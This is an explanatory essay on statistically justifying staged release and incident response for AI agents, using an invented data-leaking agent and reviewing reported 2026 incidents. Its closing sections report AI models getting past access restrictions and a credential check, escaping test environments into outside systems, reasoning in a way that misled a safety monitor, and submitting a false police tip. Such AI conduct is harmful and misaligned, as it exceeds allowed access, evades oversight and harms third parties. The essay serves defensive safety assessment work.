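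If an update made the invented agent leak records in one task in 10,000 and the developer took a week to notice, there would be more than 230 leaks at full traffic. There would be two or three if the new version handled only 1% of tasks.

Small stages are much less useful against rarer failures. A version that leaks once in a million tasks is 200 times over the limit, but has a 90% chance of getting through a month at 1% of traffic without a leak. Staging limits how many more leaks follow the first before the developer responds, but it doesn't change the chance that a given number of tasks includes a leak.

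Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to allow large-scale use. A developer can partly avoid this problem by seeking approval for a smaller amount of use at each step.

### Confidence bootstrapping

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft to show how operation without failures can justify wider release in stages. Airbus's A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while the test flights before certification might number only about 1,000. Nobody could infer from 1,000 flights that the next 100 million would be safe. But those flights, together with confidence in how engineers built and checked the software, might justify six months of operation with a small fleet.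 Six months without a failure would then help to justify another six months with a larger fleet.

How much larger can each step be? Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked this out for self-driving vehicles. The assessor states a probability P that the system has no fault that could ever cause an accident, and assumes nothing about the failure rate if it does have one. This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the system has completed some amount of operation without an accident, and the next stage is k times as long. The chance of completing that stage safely is at least the lowest value of

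(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)

for any x between 0 and 1. Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably survive the next stage too. The worst case is in between. With P = 92% and k = 5, it is at an x of about 0.7, and the formula gives 95%.

The prior confidence that the assessor needs depends on the length of the next stage and on how sure the assessor wants to be that it will be free of accidents:

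| Next stage, as a multiple of all operation so far | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Past operation adds a lot to confidence about the near future but almost nothing about the distant future. To be 95% sure that a stage 100 times as long as all earlier operation will pass without failure, the assessor must have been about 95% sure at the start.

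In one example, an assessor begins with 80% confidence and wants a 90% chance of no accidents in each stage, so k is 3. One test vehicle runs for a month, then three run for a month, then nine run for a month. If there are no accidents, these 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or about 4.3 months for the nine vehicles.

The length of each stage is measured in operation, so a growing fleet completes it in less calendar time. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that completes one safe year can run for another five. If the fleet instead adds cars at a constant rate, starting from none, its total operation rises with the square of time. It then reaches six times its first-year total after √6, or about 2.45, years, so the next stage lasts about a year and a half. Software use can grow much faster than a fleet of cars, because a developer can expand a release from 1% of traffic to all of it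 in minutes.

### Stages for the invented agent

Suppose the developer of the invented agent has 92% prior confidence and wants a 95% chance of no leaks in each stage after the first. It could give the new version 100,000 tasks in the first month, 500,000 in the second and 3 million in the third. If none of those 3.6 million tasks caused a leak, the developer could allow another 18 million, so the agent could handle full traffic from the fourth month. With 50% prior confidence, each stage could be at most a fifth as large as all the earlier ones combined, and reaching full traffic in monthly stages would take about three years.

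The first stage depends entirely on the prior because there is no operating history yet. In the worst case, the chance of a leak during that stage is 8%.

A 92% chance that the agent will never leak is not credible for anything built on a language model. Bishop and colleagues think such high confidence may be justified for a very simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, such as a mine, but not for complex driving functions that depend on machine learning. For those, they suggest starting from the weaker claim that the failure rate is, with confidence, below some very small bound. The calculation still holds approximately as long as a failure rate at that bound would produce a negligible number of failures.

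If the developer is 92% confident that the agent is within its limit of 5 leaks per billion tasks, the approximation is tolerable for the first three months, when an agent at the limit would have a 1.8% chance of a leak. In a month at full traffic, the same agent would have a 5% chance, which is the entire tolerance. Bootstrapping can therefore justify the early stages, but full release requires evidence that the leak rate is well below the limit.

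Prior confidence in a system's safety can also be badly wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further examples, and argues that risk estimates should explicitly include the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken.

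A single accident eliminates the confidence gained from bootstrapping, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues defend this result for the early stages of operation, because if a car's target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is very alarming. They accept that the method is inadequate later, since even an acceptably safe system will eventually have an accident.

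### Why ordinary alarms fail

The invented agent's limit allows an average of 0.05 leaks a month, so one leak uses 2,000% of the monthly budget. Google suggests an alarm that calls an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour. The agent's burn rate would be zero for months, jump to 14,400 in the hour of the leak, and then return to zero. Burn rates are useful because they rise before the budget runs out. With so few events there is no gradual rise, so the developer may as well call an engineer for every leak.

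A release freeze does not work well either. One leak uses up 20 months' allowance, so a freeze that lasted until the agent was back within its allowance would continue for 20 months, even if the developer fixed the fault on the first day. With a rolling four-week window, the freeze would end after four weeks, even if nobody had found the fault.

The developer can still ask whether the leaks are evidence that the agent is over its limit. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of at least one leak in its first month, so a leak in that month already counts against the limit at the 5% level, a common statistical standard. A first leak at the end of a year does not, because such an agent has about a 45% chance of leaking by then. The same calculation for larger numbers of leaks gives:

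| Leaks | Evidence against the limit if they all occur within |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month of release |
| 2 | 7 months of release |
| 3 | 16 months of release |
| 4 | 27 months of release |

A developer who checks this table after every leak will wrongly reject more than 5% of agents that are exactly at the limit, because each row checked is another chance of error.

One early leak is also less conclusive than "the 5% level" may suggest. Suppose the developer was 90% confident that the agent's leak rate was at its limit, and thought the only alternative was an average of one leak a month. Exactly one leak in the first month would reduce that confidence to 54%. The developer could not then conclude that the agent is unsafe, but would have far too little confidence in it to carry on as before.

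### A rule for the first leak

One leak is weak evidence about the failure rate, so the developer's response should depend mainly on what caused the leak. Under a workable rule, the developer first and immediately withdraws the permission that the agent used, such as sending attachments outside the company, or takes the whole agent offline if it is unclear how the data got out. The developer also stops every update except the repair. Returning to the previous version is a good option only if that version does not have the same fault.

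The developer then investigates which safeguards failed and searches its logs for earlier leaks of the same kind. It should also count the opportunities for that kind of leak. Suppose the agent leaks records while merging two customers' accounts, and it performs about 100 merges a month. If this is the first such leak in six months, the rate is one in 60 million tasks but one in 600 merges. The second figure is much more useful because the developer can see from it that the agent should stop merging accounts but can probably keep doing its other tasks.

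Before restoring the permission, the developer should find the cause, fix it, and rerun the task and many variations of it with invented records. It should also check separately that the monitor would now stop the leak if the fix failed. It can then restore the permission for 1% of traffic. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without clear improvement, so the developer should treat the repaired agent as a new version.

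During the pause, some customers will lose a service they depend on. That is a good reason to build the agent so that the developer can switch off its permissions one at a time.

### Near misses

Leaks are too rare to give early warning, but safeguards catch errors often enough to provide it. About ten of the hypothetical agent's errors get past the permission check each month, and the monitor stops nearly all of them. Each error the monitor stops is a near miss, because only the monitor prevented a leak.

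Suppose the developer investigates whenever there are 16 or more near misses in a month. If the average stays at 10, about 5% of months will trigger an investigation. If an update doubles the average to 20, the first month after it has an 84% chance of triggering one. A developer who investigated only after an actual leak would wait an average of ten months for the first one, even after the doubling.

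The published ceilings for Mythos Preview fit this pattern. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives a ceiling for attempts to get round restrictions that is 50 times the ceiling for unauthorised data transfers, although the true ratio may be different.

Near misses are seriously limited as a warning because they occur only where there is a safeguard. If the agent writes records to an unprotected log, the first sign of trouble is a leak. Near-miss counts can also rise because monitoring has improved. For Bishop and colleagues, the main uncertainty about using such indicators is how they relate to actual accidents.

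The developer should also record the agent's version, which safeguard acted, and whether it was right to act. If a log shows only that the monitor failed four times, an assessor can't tell whether those failures were false alarms or missed leaks. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to allow for such gaps cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

Reviewers also have to take warnings seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise). As a result, the models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have.

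### How much evidence survives an update?

A developer who updates the agent has to decide how much the old version's failure-free record still counts. Counting it in full assumes that the update made nothing worse, but starting over wastes expensive evidence. Some regulators accept arguments that a new system is no worse than an existing one, as in the US "substantial equivalence" test for medical devices. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) points out that such rules do not specify how much weight the old evidence should get.

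They calculate this for a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive in the summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, a tenth of the limit of 1 in 1,000.

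Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence that the car meets its summer limit is 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Further winter driving raises that confidence by less and less, because it cannot show whether summer is worse than winter.

In the same proportions, 1,000 scenarios correspond to 200 million tasks for the invented agent, with its limit of 5 in a billion. That is 20 months of traffic. Twenty clean months with the old version would replace about two and a half months with the new one. Even this may be generous, because the car's software stayed the same in the example, whereas a new language model can change how the agent handles every kind of task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

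The old version's record counts for more when the developer has better evidence that the update is no worse. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, the invented agent needs three years of new testing if the developer is 80% confident of this, but only four months at 99%. Replaying a million past tasks with both versions would help raise that confidence, but it would probably not reveal a new kind of leak that happens once in 10 million tasks.

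When a developer replaces a model, it should measure again how often each safeguard misses errors, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. A permission check that missed 1 in 100 of the old model's errors might miss a larger share of the new model's.

Frequent updates make all of this harder. In the staged release above, a new version reaches full traffic in its fourth month, so a developer who updates the agent every three months would replace each version just before that point.

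### What happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their models' work in 2026 after failures that their tests had not predicted.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model got past restrictions on outside access and posted its results publicly, although it had been told to share them only on Slack. In another case it evaded a check on its use of credentials. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because each step of a forbidden plan can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI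 judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

One of those low-severity cases was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. This near miss deserved a higher rating based on what it could have done.

Limited access had been back for several weeks when OpenAI published its account on 20 July. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in that time, but did not say how many tasks the model had done, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The pause could not undo the public post. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other researchers had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it.

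A failure at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic started searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had found the three intrusions described earlier among 141,006 runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

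The earlier search had missed some runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth intrusion, which dated from January, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This discovery prompted the search of 481 million transcripts.

Although these tests were not a release, they could still expose people to harm. The models ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers, and each of the seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A stage with few runs can still be dangerous if each run is long and has few safeguards.

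After the intrusions, Anthropic paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it built software that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Some training environments stayed closed until someone reviewed them by hand. The company had used a similar condition in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after repairs. Requiring repairs is a better way to end a freeze than waiting for a window to expire, because work resumes only once someone has fixed the fault.

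The first explanation of the intrusions was incomplete. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a configuration mistake had left internet access open and the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The tests had resumed by then. Resuming them was defensible because cutting off the internet protects outsiders however the models reason. Relying on better behaviour from the models would have been much harder to defend, because in a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

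One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the real systems as simulated. A developer should therefore test a new safeguard on the actual incident before relying on it.

The third case involved much less harm. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip claiming that it had seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

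Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. Anthropic counts this among cases with minimal real-world impact, which is true of the outcome, but it can't take credit for a spam label on someone else's website as a safeguard. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

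| Case | Exposure | Delay | Response | Numerical limit that triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use, amount not published | Not published | Paused access, then restored it with new tests and monitoring | None reported |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | 141,006 test runs | Up to about three months before discovery | Stopped cybersecurity tests the same day | None reported |
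| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Outside the first search | About seven months before discovery | Widened the search to 481 million transcripts | None reported |
| False police tip | Not published | 81 days before the police knew | Turned off internet access for internal evaluations | None reported |

Individual failures, or another company's disclosure, prompted these responses. This broadly follows the rule for a first leak, and in both July cases the developer stopped the risky work instead of waiting to measure a failure rate. The weakness was that the responses came late. If the faulty update that leaks once in 10,000 tasks ran at full traffic for 81 days before anyone noticed, the invented agent would leak about 2,700 times, and a rule to pause after the first leak would not reduce that number.

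Slow detection also postpones a company's legal duty to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that this duty begins only when the company knows about an incident. This gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report than one that monitors carefully.

A developer can set a limit on how long leaks go unreported. For example, it could plant 1,000 invented leaks a month among the agent's tasks and require its monitoring to report 99% of them within an hour. This target would be much easier to test than a limit on the leak rate, because the first month would produce enough data to show whether the developer was meeting it, at least for the kinds of leak it had thought to plant.
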